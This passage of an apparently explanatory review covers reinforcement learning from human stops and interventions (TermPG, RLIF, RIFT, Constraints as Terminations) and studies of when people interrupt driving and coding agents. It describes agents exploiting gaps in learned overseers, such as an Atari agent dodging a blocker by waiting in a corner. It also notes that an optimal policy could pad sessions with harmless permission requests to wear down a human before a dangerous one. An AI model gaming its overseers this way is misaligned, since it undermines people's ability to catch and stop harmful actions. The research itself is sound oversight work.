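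The fixed-discount ablation supports this explanation. The program gave that agent the estimated total directly, so the agent had nothing to remember, but it did no better than the plain agent in any of the four arcade games. Better memory alone probably would not have helped the recurrent agent in those games.

The recurrent baseline may also have been poorly set up. Tennenholtz and colleagues mostly used default settings and don't describe the size of the recurrent network or any attempt to tune it. They also didn't try a recurrent agent with the survival discount, which would have shown whether the agent needs an explicit total.

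In 2023, Tennenholtz and colleagues found a similar pattern with different methods. In their experiments on film recommendations, MuZero did worse when it received the last 30 observations than when it received none, except when the users' memories were very short. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, performed about the same as a simpler network. They suggest combining a network that reads recent events in detail with a running total for everything older.

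The simulated people in both experiments keep a running total, so an agent that learns from raw history has to consider many possibilities that are false for them. Some of those possibilities might be true of real people.

### Five people and 512 stops

In the human-model test, people judged recorded drives rather than stopping an agent as it learned. Tennenholtz and colleagues first trained a driving agent with no observer and saved copies of it at different stages. They used the copies to record more than 5,000 drives, ranging from random to expert. Five people then watched randomly chosen recordings and were told to stop the car when its driving made them continually uncomfortable. The instructions were deliberately vague to allow for different tastes.

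This produced 512 stops. Tennenholtz and colleagues trained a classifier to predict them, then used it in place of the passenger while training TermPG and the baselines to drive.

The classifier seems to share TermPG's main assumption, that each step has a cost and the costs add up. Tennenholtz and colleagues plot the error in TermPG's cost estimates for this passenger as well as for the one who dislikes coins. A real person's true hidden costs are unknown, so the plot only makes sense if the classifier works this way. If so, TermPG only had to recover a model of the same form as its own.

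Tennenholtz and colleagues nevertheless cite this test as evidence that a sum of costs can describe human preferences well. Comparing the classifier's accuracy on new stops with that of a model that doesn't add up costs would give better evidence. They chose the 35-step window for its accuracy on held-out data but don't report that accuracy, or how often the five people agreed with one another. The five averaged about 100 stops each, so the classifier may describe a mix of their standards that none of them holds.

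A learning agent can also exploit the classifier's mistakes. The recordings came from drivers that had never had to please a passenger. As TermPG changes its driving to avoid stops, it can end up in situations that none of the five people judged, where the classifier has to extrapolate. If the classifier wrongly classes an unpleasant manoeuvre as acceptable, training gives the agent an incentive to keep using it. Tennenholtz and colleagues do not report showing the final drives to the same five people, which would have been the obvious way to check for this.

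Even if the classifier were perfect, the table wouldn't show whether the passengers are better off. It gives only the reward for overtaking, not the number of stops or coins or how uncomfortable the drives were. A high score means the agent earned a lot of that reward before the observer stopped it, which it can do partly by driving more aggressively whenever it has little left to lose.

### Since 2022

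Tennenholtz and colleagues released the code for TermPG and Backseat Driver on GitHub, so other researchers could run the missing comparisons. As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication. NeurIPS accepted the paper as a poster, and the conference page includes the abstract but no reviews.

Most later work has taken other approaches. The 2023 paper on film recommendations doesn't include TermPG in its comparison of methods. Menkes and colleagues removed the human from training, arguing that people in the real world usually have to work with an agent whose policy is already fixed. Their experiments therefore don't test whether an agent can learn from being stopped.

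Backseat Driver doesn't seem to have become a common benchmark either. Researchers still use MinAtar, including in the 2026 paper with the high scores, but they use the ordinary version, in which only the game's rules can end an episode.

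## What other ways are there to train on stops, and when do they fail?

TermPG learns what the observer dislikes and plans around the chance of being stopped. Most other methods use each stop directly to replace a bad action, close off part of the world or lower the agent's score, without modeling the observer. They are simpler, and several have worked on real robots. But they need something in place of the model, such as a list of known limits or an agent that is already fairly good.

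### Blocking an action before it happens

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch an agent play a slowed-down video game and block any catastrophic action. The program replaced each blocked action with a safe one, penalized the agent, and let play continue. After about 4.5 hours, a neural network called the blocker, trained on the person's decisions, took over the blocking.

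They tried this on three Atari games. A catastrophe meant moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, or losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the death rate in Road Runner fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

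In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level, which earned the agent more points than moving on to the second. An earlier version of the blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, which was to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer. The blocker presumably had too few examples of that corner to recognise the danger. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. An agent that searches for reward will also find the errors in whatever program replaces the person. The classifier that replaced human passengers in the driving game has the same weakness.

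Saunders and colleagues penalised catastrophes without blocking them in Pong and Road Runner. The penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn, but the agent never completely stopped causing catastrophes. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Once an agent avoids a mistake, it no longer gets examples of that mistake to learn from, and its network gradually loses what it learned from earlier ones.

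Good behaviour also makes the observer's job longer. The time a person has to watch is

seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes would attempt about one per 100,000 observations, so collecting the same training set would take 110 days. A more accurate blocker would help, and *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) reports about 20% higher accuracy for a blocker that uses a model of the environment than for one that doesn't.

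In these tests, the agent could avoid every catastrophe at the last moment. A passenger who loses patience after the fifth lane change doesn't fit this scheme well, because the fifth change may be no worse than the first.

### Closing off parts of the world

An emergency stop halts the agent without showing it what it should have done. *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, 2019) uses such stops to speed up learning. The agent has an ordinary task reward, but the episode ends whenever it enters a state that an expert would rarely visit. For example, a robot that has to cross a room gets stopped if it wanders into the next one, so it has fewer states to explore.

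The possible loss from this is easy to bound. Compared with the expert, the best policy under the stops loses at most

H × Σ h(s)

where H is the length of an episode, h(s) is the chance that the expert visits state s during an episode, and the sum runs over the closed states. If the episode has 100 steps and these chances add up to 2%, the agent loses at most 2 points out of a possible 100. Closing states that the expert never visits costs nothing.

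Ainsworth and colleagues also built automatic stops from recordings of an expert. In a small grid world, ten recordings were enough to choose well which states to close. Closing half the states made learning much faster and barely affected the final score. In a simulation of a running cheetah, many agents without stops learned to flip over and scoot along the ground. Agents with stops were kept out of those positions and learned to run faster.

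These stops depend only on the present state, but Ainsworth and colleagues also propose, without testing it, one that triggers when the agent has visited a state more often than the expert did. The agent's state then has to include a visit count for every location, much as the TerMDP's state includes the accumulated cost. Each location has its own firm limit, whereas the TerMDP's observer adds all costs into one total.

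### Stops as the only reward

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trains a robot on interventions alone, with no task reward. The step just before a person intervenes gets a reward of −1, and every other step gets 0. The person may take over for a few steps and then hand back control.

They argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitates the driver learns to brake hard, while a car trained on the −1 reward learns to avoid that situation.

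This worked well on a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, reaching 100% success after six rounds and 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, reaching 95% success after seven rounds.

In simulations, Luo and colleagues varied when the expert intervened. One kind of expert usually intervened when a separate estimate of action quality rated the agent's action worse than the expert's by some margin. The other kind intervened at random. On a walking task, with an expert who could only reach about 20% of the reference score, the agent scored 103% with well-timed interventions and 19% with random ones. On a hopping task, the average score fell only from 109% to 91%. Random interventions don't show which actions are bad, so the hopper must have learned from something else, such as its starting data or the expert's actions during takeovers.

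The well-timed expert compared every action with a better one, but a person with a stop button may object to only a few things.

### Ending episodes to enforce known limits

When the designer knows exactly what the agent must not do, the observer can be a few lines of code. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) give the agent a cost budget and end the episode when it runs out. The agent sees its costs, and its state can include their running total. This setup is close to a TerMDP, but with visible costs and a firm limit instead of a logistic curve. They prove that in a deterministic world, if the reward for being terminated is low enough, the best policy is also the best one that stays within the budget.

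The agent saves time by not exploring what lies beyond the limit, but it gets no practice at recovering from a violation. With many limits, it may learn nothing. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged robot with more than 60 limits on things like torque, joint speed and posture. When every violation ended the rewards, the robot scored zero. They suggest that an untrained robot is always breaking some limit, so it never gets any reward to learn from.

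Their solution, called Constraints as Terminations, makes the loss proportional to the violation:

δ = max over limits i of [ pᵢ × min(1, violationᵢ / recent maximumᵢ) ]

Here pᵢ is the highest stopping probability for limit i, and the recent maximum is a running average of the worst violations in training. The program multiplies the present reward and all later ones by 1 − δ. If the robot exceeds its torque limit by half the recent maximum and pᵢ is 0.25, then δ is 0.125. After ten such steps in a row, later rewards count for 26% of their full value.

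This uses the same survival discount, but an episode doesn't have to end when the robot breaks a limit, so the robot keeps moving and can learn to recover. Because the program uses the probability in place of a real stop, it also avoids the double counting that probably affects TermPG.

Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 for collisions and hard footfalls, and for everything else raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. On flat ground in simulation, their robot scored 683 and broke its torque limit 0.5% of the time. A more complicated constrained method scored 593 and broke it 8% of the time. A real robot then crossed stairs, a slope and a platform with an average success rate of 79%. Expressing the walking task itself as a limit raised success to 91%, but also raised torque violations from 0.5% to 1.7% of the time.

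Other robotics groups have adopted the method. *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) uses it to train safer policies for robot hardware, and *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses it for catching and steadying a tumbling object. The second paper notes that a designer can add a limit without retuning the others, because only the worst violation counts. Counting only the worst violation is convenient for engineering limits but would be wrong for the irritated passenger, whose small annoyances add up.

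Firm limits can still work if they start loose. In *Flip Stunts on Bicycle Robots using Iterative Motion Imitation*, Kim, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) taught a real bicycle robot to do front flips. A hard landing can fracture this robot and too much current shuts it down, so it cannot practise recovering from either. Their program ends an episode at any violation, but it begins with generous limits and tightens them as the robot improves.

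A limit with p below 1 does not guarantee that the agent will obey it. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) explain that the best policy will break such a limit whenever the extra reward is worth more than the expected loss. In their simulation of a four-legged robot with an arm on the Moon, the method cut the time spent violating these soft limits by up to a factor of ten, and the robot never broke a limit with p = 1.

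Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also found that negative rewards can encourage violations. Suppose the robot gets −4 for a jerky movement. If it breaks a limit at the same time and δ is 0.5, the program halves the penalty to −2. The car that loses a point per step and grabs coins to end the trip has the same problem. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid it by rewarding smooth movement instead of penalising jerks.

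### Never stopped, and still useless

Avoiding stops can be a poor guide to what the observer wants when there is no task reward. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives an example with a simulated lunar lander, which the observer stops if it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops could either land gently or never go near the ground, and it learned to stay up.

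To describe the problem exactly, they represent each policy by the share of its time that it spends on each pair of state and action, written d(s,a), with later steps counting for less. If φ(s,a) is the chance of a stop for that pair, the policy's stop rate is

Σ d(s,a) × φ(s,a)

The possible values of d form a polytope, a solid with flat sides. Because the stop rate is a weighted sum of the entries of d, it is lowest on a face, an edge or a corner of the polytope. Every point there is a least-stopped policy, and the stops give no reason to prefer one over another.

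In the two-lane road example, suppose the passenger objects only when the car leaves a clear lane. To be stopped least, the car must stay in its lane when it is clear, but it can do anything when a truck blocks it. The least-stopped policies form an edge. At one end the car always waits behind trucks, and at the other it always changes lanes to avoid them. Starting in a clear lane, with a discount of 0.9, the first policy earns 7.53 and the second 8.47.

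Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative an observer is by the largest gap in true reward between two least-stopped policies, where a smaller gap means more informative stops. If the observer objects to every action except the best one, only one policy is least-stopped and the gap is zero. The gap can be large when the observer objects only to one terrible action in one state, since the agent can still do almost anything else without being stopped.

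However, an observer can be wrong even when the gap is small. A passenger who objects to every lane change also leaves the car only one policy, waiting behind every truck. The gap is zero, so this passenger counts as perfectly informative, yet the car earns 7.53 when it could earn 8.47. The gap measures how much choice the stops leave, and it is useful only if one of the remaining policies is good.

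### Staying close to what already works

When several policies tie for being stopped least, choosing between them requires something other than the stops. Pronovost and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing is always right, because whichever of these policies it picks, another would have been better for some task.

RLIF, as they analyse it, uses an algorithm that also rewards random behaviour. Among the least-stopped policies, it therefore prefers one that keeps its options open, whether or not this helps with the task. Their alternative, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy, typically one trained to imitate demonstrations, and tries to stay close to it. It maximises the discounted sum of

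−φ(s,a) − ω × KL(π(s) ‖ π₀(s))

The KL term measures how far the new policy's action probabilities in state s are from those of the prior policy π₀, and ω sets the term's weight.

In a one-off decision, RIFT multiplies the prior probability of each action by e^(−φ/ω) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With ω = 0.001, the setting for the lunar lander, a 1% risk of a stop lowers an action's odds relative to a risk-free action by a factor of about 22,000. Two risk-free actions keep the relative odds they had in the prior.

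Pronovost and colleagues prove that RIFT lowers the prior's stop rate unless that rate is already as low as possible. The theorem doesn't cover success at the task, which depends on whether the prior contains useful information that the stops lack. They checked this with a prior trained only on the stops. That prior succeeded nearly half the time, and RIFT hardly improved it.

With better priors, RIFT beat RLIF on the lander, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker. Its lead was largest when the stops were uninformative and the prior was good. RIFT also worked with an observer who objected to how fast the expert landed. The agent learned to come down more slowly, and to circle back and try again if the first attempt failed, though neither behaviour appeared in the expert or the prior.

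Agents trained with RIFT can still fail in ways the observer's standards don't cover. When the observer's rule covered only horizontal motion or position, some RIFT landers crashed into the ground.

### Late stops and false stops

People react late, and sometimes they press the button without good reason. The table gives success rates on the lunar lander. The delay is the number of steps between the offence and the stop. The false-stop rate is the chance that the observer wrongly stops an episode about as long as a successful landing. The version of RLIF used here learns only from emergency stops, not from takeovers.

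| Condition | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.62 ± 0.16 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| Delay of 8 steps | 0.27 ± 0.25 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Delay of 16 steps | 0.39 ± 0.20 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| Delay of 32 steps | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| Delay of 64 steps | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| 60% false stops | 0.56 ± 0.14 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |
| 90% false stops | 0.67 ± 0.14 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 98% false stops | 0.43 ± 0.19 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
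| 99% false stops | 0.59 ± 0.24 | 0.61 ± 0.17 |

If a stop is delayed, the penalty falls on whatever the agent is doing when the stop arrives. With a delay of 32 steps, RLIF almost never landed. RIFT was unaffected, presumably because the prior already contained most of what it needed to land.

False stops hurt RIFT much more than missed stops do, because they cut episodes short and the agent sees fewer landings. Pronovost and colleagues write that RIFT stays significantly better than RLIF even at extreme noise levels. This holds up to 98% noise, but at 99% the two are indistinguishable. Missed stops only make the average penalty smaller. When the observer missed 99% of the stops it should have made, RIFT still succeeded 95% of the time.

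All these observers were programs, and most of them compared the agent's action with that of a nearly perfect player. The theory also assumes that the chance of a stop depends only on the present state and action. The delay test breaks this assumption in only one way, and an observer who adds up annoyances would break it in another. RIFT would then need the running total of annoyance as part of its state, and it has no way to estimate that total.

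### Does anything come after a stop?

Every method that estimates values has to decide what a stop means for the future. The agent learns the value of an action by moving its estimate towards a target. Let e be 1 if the observer stops the agent and 0 otherwise, and let V(s′) be the estimated value of the next state. Leaving out RIFT's closeness term, there are two possible targets for a stopped step:

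- Termination: −e
- Truncation: −e + γV(s′)

If a stop is treated as termination, the next state is given a value of zero. If it is treated as truncation, the agent still gets the penalty, but the value estimate also includes what the agent would have earned if the episode had continued.

Treating a stop as termination instead of truncation can change the target a lot. Suppose the next state is worth 20, γ is 0.99, and the only reward is a penalty of 1 for being stopped. A step without a stop has a target of 19.8. A step with a stop has a target of 18.8 under truncation and −1 under termination. If the penalty is set to zero, stopped and unstopped steps have the same target under truncation, but a stop still lowers the target by 19.8 under termination.

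Pronovost and colleagues ran this test on the lunar lander. They gave the agent no penalty for stops and trained it only to stay close to its prior policy, so its behavior should not have changed. When stops were treated as terminations, the agent learned to avoid them anyway, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore recommend treating stops as truncations.

Tennenholtz and colleagues do the opposite and treat every stop in the TerMDP as a termination.

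These recommendations differ because they address different problems. In the TerMDP, there is a task reward, and the observer is still present when the agent is evaluated. A stopped car earns nothing more, so zero is the correct value after a stop. Truncation would value a car with three coins and 30 steps left at about 30 points, when its expected return is only 16.2. In the experiments with RIFT, the task reward is unknown, and the observer is gone when the agent is evaluated. The stops are only a way of giving feedback during training. Treating them as part of the world teaches the agent about a danger it won't face later, and outweighs the prior's information about the task.

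The methods of Ainsworth and colleagues and of Chane-Sane and colleagues show that more matters than whether the observer is present. Their agents also have to work without the stops they trained on. But these agents have a task reward, and the designers want them to give up some of it to stay within limits. The designers intend the future reward they lose when stopped as a penalty.

This suggests using termination if a stop really ends the agent's rewards, or if there is a trustworthy task reward and the designer wants the agent to act as though a stop ended that reward. Otherwise truncation would be better, with a separate penalty if the stop signals disapproval.

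If a user deletes a shopping app, training should treat the stop as termination, because the shop earns nothing more from that user. If a test driver halts a prototype, training should treat the stop as truncation, because the driver won't be in the finished car. Halting the car for a lunch break shouldn't lead to a penalty either. Safe interruptibility concerns whether an agent should ignore stops even when they do reduce its reward.

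With truncation, if the observer always stops the agent at the same point, the agent never sees what comes next and has to estimate V(s′) from other states. If the estimate is too high, it can make the forbidden region attractive to the agent despite the penalty. Takeovers partly avoid this problem because the episode continues and the agent can observe what follows.

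## How do real people decide to stop an agent, and can they be helped to decide better?

In the TerMDP, observers add up their annoyances, may forget them after a while, and apply the same standards in every episode. Research on trust in automation, self-driving cars and coding agents provides evidence on all three assumptions, though most of it had other purposes.

### Trust falls faster than it rises

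If annoyance accumulates, each mistake by a machine should lower a person's trust by a similar amount. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, showed 75 people pictures and then tested their memory in 40 trials. In each trial, the person picked which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from a program, and gave a final answer. They then learned whether that answer was right and rated their trust in the program from 0 to 100. The program was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time.

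| First answer | Program's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Bad advice lowered trust about three times as much as good advice raised it. The program's overall reliability did not significantly affect the size of these changes. This fits a TerMDP in which each mistake has a fixed cost and each success has a small negative cost.

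But the changes in trust don't simply add up. The 70% program made 12 mistakes in 40 trials and the 90% program made four. If the changes did add up, replacing eight mistakes with eight successes would raise trust by 39 to 55 points, but the two groups ended 25 points apart, at 56.6 and 81.6. Ratings can't go past the ends of the scale, which may explain some of the shortfall, but Yang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which trust settled at a steady level after repeated use of the same machine. Trust would settle like this if the effects of earlier trials faded, and would usually keep drifting if they never did.

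They also describe a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials. A pump failed on trials 26 and 40, and trust dropped sharply both times. Lee and Moray's model has the same form as a fading total, since it calculates trust after each trial from the trust after the previous one, the plant's output and any pump fault.

The table also shows that when people had the right answer and the program gave bad advice, they lost 5.0 points of trust if they followed it and 3.7 if they didn't. The TerMDP has trouble with this difference because its hidden cost depends only on the agent's state and action, and the program did the same thing in both cases. To capture the difference, the state would also have to record what the observer did.

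Averages can also hide large differences between people. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, had 130 people look for threats in drone photos with the help of a detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time. Over 100 trials, one group adjusted its trust roughly in line with probability theory, another hardly trusted the detector at all, and a third swung widely between trust and distrust. A lower tolerance could represent the second group, but the third would need larger penalties for mistakes and larger credits for successes.

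### From trust to takeovers

People can distrust a self-driving car without taking over from it. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) measured both trust and takeovers in a driving simulator in *How Can I Trust You?*. Their 40 participants could watch YouTube while the car drove itself along a motorway. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. The second had heavy rain and four slight swerves, and the researchers told participants that half their pay depended on how well it went.

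They took control an average of 1.32 times in the first drive and 3.32 times in the second. Their average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.72 in the first drive and 3.77 in the second. The TerMDP can represent the rain and the swerves as costly states or actions, but the money is different because it changes how much the observer has at stake without changing how the car behaves. The second drive combined all three, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

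In a third drive, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane, for about 20 seconds each time. This happened early in the trip for half the drivers and late for the other half. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, which is not a significant difference. This fits an observer who gives an offence the same weight whenever it happens.

Trust then recovered fully in the early-failure group, so a model in which offences always count in full looks wrong for these drivers. The recovery doesn't settle which model should replace it, because trust would recover whether offences dropped out of a memory window, faded gradually, or were offset by a small credit for each minute of good driving. To separate forgetting from forgiveness, an experiment would have to compare a stretch of good driving with a break of the same length.

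The takeover counts compare only the first two drives, so the recovery was shown for trust but not for how often drivers took over. There is some evidence that trust and takeovers are related. In *Under pressure*, another simulation of an automated car, drivers who left the car in control after a failure reported more trust in that situation than drivers who took over. This correlation doesn't show whether the trust or the decision came first.

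Ebinger's drivers also show that observers don't see everything. They looked at the video for 42% of the uneventful drive and 27% of the risky one. The TerMDP's observer notices every action, but a person who trusts the car looks away and misses things that would have annoyed them. A good record therefore affects which offences the person notices, as well as how much tolerance they have left.

### Users who leave for good

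Recommender systems are one of the main examples Tennenholtz and colleagues give for their model, but the theory of them is more developed than the measurements. Two 2022 papers treat recommendation as a bandit problem.

*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) assumes that dissatisfied users may leave for good. Users belong to different types with different tastes, and the program has to infer a user's type from their responses. The paper gives an efficient learning algorithm for two types. Unlike in the TerMDP, standards can differ from one user to the next.

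*Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* (2022) lets the chance that a user leaves depend on both current and previous experience. It recommends trying new kinds of items when the user is unlikely to leave. Whether this is good advice depends on the user's memory. If the user never forgets, the first offence in a long episode does the most harm, so the agent should avoid experimenting on a contented user. If the user soon forgets, the experiment does little harm.

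Both papers assume a rule for when users leave and work out how the program should respond, so they are not evidence that real users follow either rule.

### Interrupting a coding agent

The largest record of people stopping agents comes from software development, where a program writes code and runs commands while its user watches. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn is the work the agent does after one instruction. Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

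At the same time, the share of sessions in which users let the agent act without approving each step rose from about 20% to over 40%. Anthropic explains both trends by suggesting that new users check every action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Some of the change may also come from people who dislike the product leaving before their 700th session. On either explanation, the chance of a stop depends on the observer's experience as well as the agent's behaviour. The TerMDP doesn't allow for this because it assumes the observer's standards are fixed.

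Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had agreed to share them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and the rate was stable over the eight months of data. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because the rate was measured over calendar time rather than as individual users gained experience.

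Interruptions were especially common after Claude Code's command for presenting a finished plan before carrying it out. The command made up only 0.1% of all the agents' commands, but it was the last one before 14.7% of interruptions. People apparently read the plan, disagree, and stop the agent before it changes any code. The TerMDP models this brief spike poorly because each cost stays in its running total after the step that caused it. To reproduce the spike, the model would have to give the plan a large cost and the next action an almost equally large credit.

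Many interruptions are also unrelated to disapproval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reproduces Anthropic's list of reasons for interrupting an agent. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). But some users stopped the agent because they already had enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their mind about the task (5%). A program that treated these stops as complaints would learn to assign a low value to whatever the agent was doing at the time.

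The observer's memory also carries over from one task to the next. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 20 web tasks each with an agent that could click and type for them. Some participants took over before anything had gone wrong, especially on tasks they had to repeat earlier because of the agent's errors. The survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that developers want coding agents to pause where they have seen agents make mistakes. A TerMDP leaves out this carryover, because its total goes back to zero at the start of every episode.

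Guo and colleagues' participants fell into four groups: those who intervened late and kept control, those who traded control back and forth throughout, those who stepped in briefly and handed it back, and those who never intervened. An agent supervised by someone in the fourth group would learn from the lack of interventions that everything it did was fine.

Giving up on an agent follows a different pattern from interrupting it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 sessions and counted a session as abandoned if it ran into trouble, failed, and produced no code. This happened in 19% of troubled sessions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and in 5% to 7% for everyone else. Users who know the task therefore give up less often, while users with more sessions interrupt more often. These are two different kinds of experience,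 but it would be hard to fit both patterns with a single tolerance for every way of stopping.

Abandonment is the closest match to a stop in the TerMDP, after which the agent earns nothing more. It is also the hardest to find in Baumann and colleagues' data, which come from logs saved alongside finished code. If a user throws everything away, the log usually disappears too.

### Observers who tire

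In the TerMDP, an agent's harmless actions don't change the chance that the observer will object to its next harmful one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which this assumption failed badly. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one routine permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command.

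Only 13.6% of the testers refused the request. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% refused after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of such requests.

The TerMDP can reproduce this decline. Going from 17% to 5% requires C − b to fall by about 1.36, so over 50 requests each harmless one would need a hidden cost of about −0.027. That may be fine for predicting when people object, but it is a terrible guide to behaviour, because the best policy would then include padding a session with harmless requests before making a dangerous one.

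### Helping a person choose when to take over

If people stop agents at the wrong moments, one response is to train the person instead of the agent. Menkes and colleagues do this in their 2025 version of the TerMDP, where the person can take over for h steps, at a penalty of c, to raise the pair's total reward. The agent's policy and the person's own way of driving are both fixed.

With full information, this is an ordinary planning problem. The person should take over whenever

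expected reward from h steps of human control + value of what follows − c > value of leaving the agent in control for now

Suppose that over the next few seconds the agent would earn 6 points and the person would earn 9, that both would end up in equally good positions, and that taking over carries a 2-point penalty. Taking over is the better choice, because it yields 7 points instead of 6. But someone who wrongly expects the agent to earn 8 will leave it alone and lose a point. The decision is hard because the person has to predict what the agent will do without knowing its policy.

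Menkes and colleagues therefore show the person a few recorded episodes beforehand, as a summary of how the agent behaves. They argue that choosing episodes to help the viewer predict the agent's action in any situation may waste the viewer's attention. For example, a car that changes lanes for no reason on an empty road is driving imperfectly, but it loses no time and endangers nobody, so the viewer doesn't need to know about it.

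People supervising the driving game in 2022 often stopped a car for that kind of pointless weaving. In the 2022 model, such a stop is useful information about what the passenger dislikes, but in the 2025 model it is a mistake that lowers the team's payoff by c.

Three proposed methods for scoring a summary each replace the human viewer with a program, train it on the summary alone, and test it on episodes it wasn't trained on.

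1. **Uncertainty.** Several neural networks learn from the summary to estimate the total reward that follows an action. The score is the variance of their estimates, divided by the variance of networks trained on all the recordings, and averaged over the test episodes. Lower is better.
2. **Error in values.** The score is the average squared difference between the mean estimate of the summary-trained networks and that of the fully trained ones. Again, lower is better.
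3. **Predicting actions.** A classifier learns from the summary which action the agent takes in each state. The score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the agent's real actions. Higher is better, so a probability of 0.8 scores −0.22 and a probability of 0.2 scores −1.61.

The first score is meant to favour summaries that cover complicated situations, where even the fully trained networks disagree, but dividing by that disagreement seems to make those situations count for less. A summary therefore gains more by reducing uncertainty in situations where the full recordings leave little of it. The score also rewards networks for agreeing on a wrong answer, which the second score would detect. The third score is close to the approach Menkes and colleagues had criticised, since it gives full weight to predicting the car's lane changes on an empty road.

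Testing every possible summary is impractical because there are over eight trillion ways to choose five episodes from a thousand, and each choice requires training new models. Menkes and colleagues instead use a genetic algorithm, which starts with random summaries and scores them. In each round, it keeps some of the good summaries, makes new ones by mixing episodes from two good ones, and adds a few more at random. Scores improved over the rounds for all three measures.

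### Left-lane trouble

In a pilot study, Menkes and colleagues showed people a summary of an agent and asked them to pick out the same agent from several with clearly different policies. People relied mainly on collisions. They tended to match a summary that included a crash with other scenes that included crashes, even when the cars differed in speed and in how often they changed lanes. A classifier that learns from states and actions gives no special weight to crashes, so a summary that works for the classifier may mislead a human.

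The main study had 160 participants and used a simulated four-lane highway. The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it could do only one thing, either speed up or slow down. Each participant watched a summary with either a high or a low score. The summaries had five episodes because people in the pilot had found seven too long. Participants then answered ten questions, each time looking at two scenes paused partway through and choosing the one in which they would take over. Only the five questions with a right answer counted.

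Participants who had seen high-scoring summaries chose better (p = 0.02), and were more likely to recognise that the car needed help in the left lane. This is decent evidence that the choice of episodes matters. It is weaker evidence for the method as a whole:

- Only the third score was tested, so nothing is known about whether the other two help people.
- The comparison was with low-scoring summaries, and not with random episodes or none at all. A bad summary may simply have left out the left lane.
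- Nobody took over a car. Participants compared paused scenes with no time pressure, and the cost c and the length h played no part in their answers.
- Being asked to choose one of two scenes is easier than watching a long drive in which usually nothing needs doing.

The flaw was also unusually simple, so the warning "Don't trust it in the left lane" would probably have worked as well as any set of videos. Summaries would be more valuable for an agent whose faults nobody can describe in a sentence, but it would also be harder to know which episodes to show.

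### Asking at better moments

Another option is for the agent to ask for help when the person is likely to want to step in. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict interventions from the history of a task. Their best model was right on 85.3% of steps, the same as a rule that never predicts an intervention. The model did find some interventions, but its F1 score was only 0.30. F1 balances misses against false alarms, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

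Users still seemed to like the result. When an agent used these predictions to decide when to check in, its ratings were 36.8% higher on average than the earlier version's. But only four of the 16 people who rated it had also used the earlier version, so the comparison is mostly between different people.

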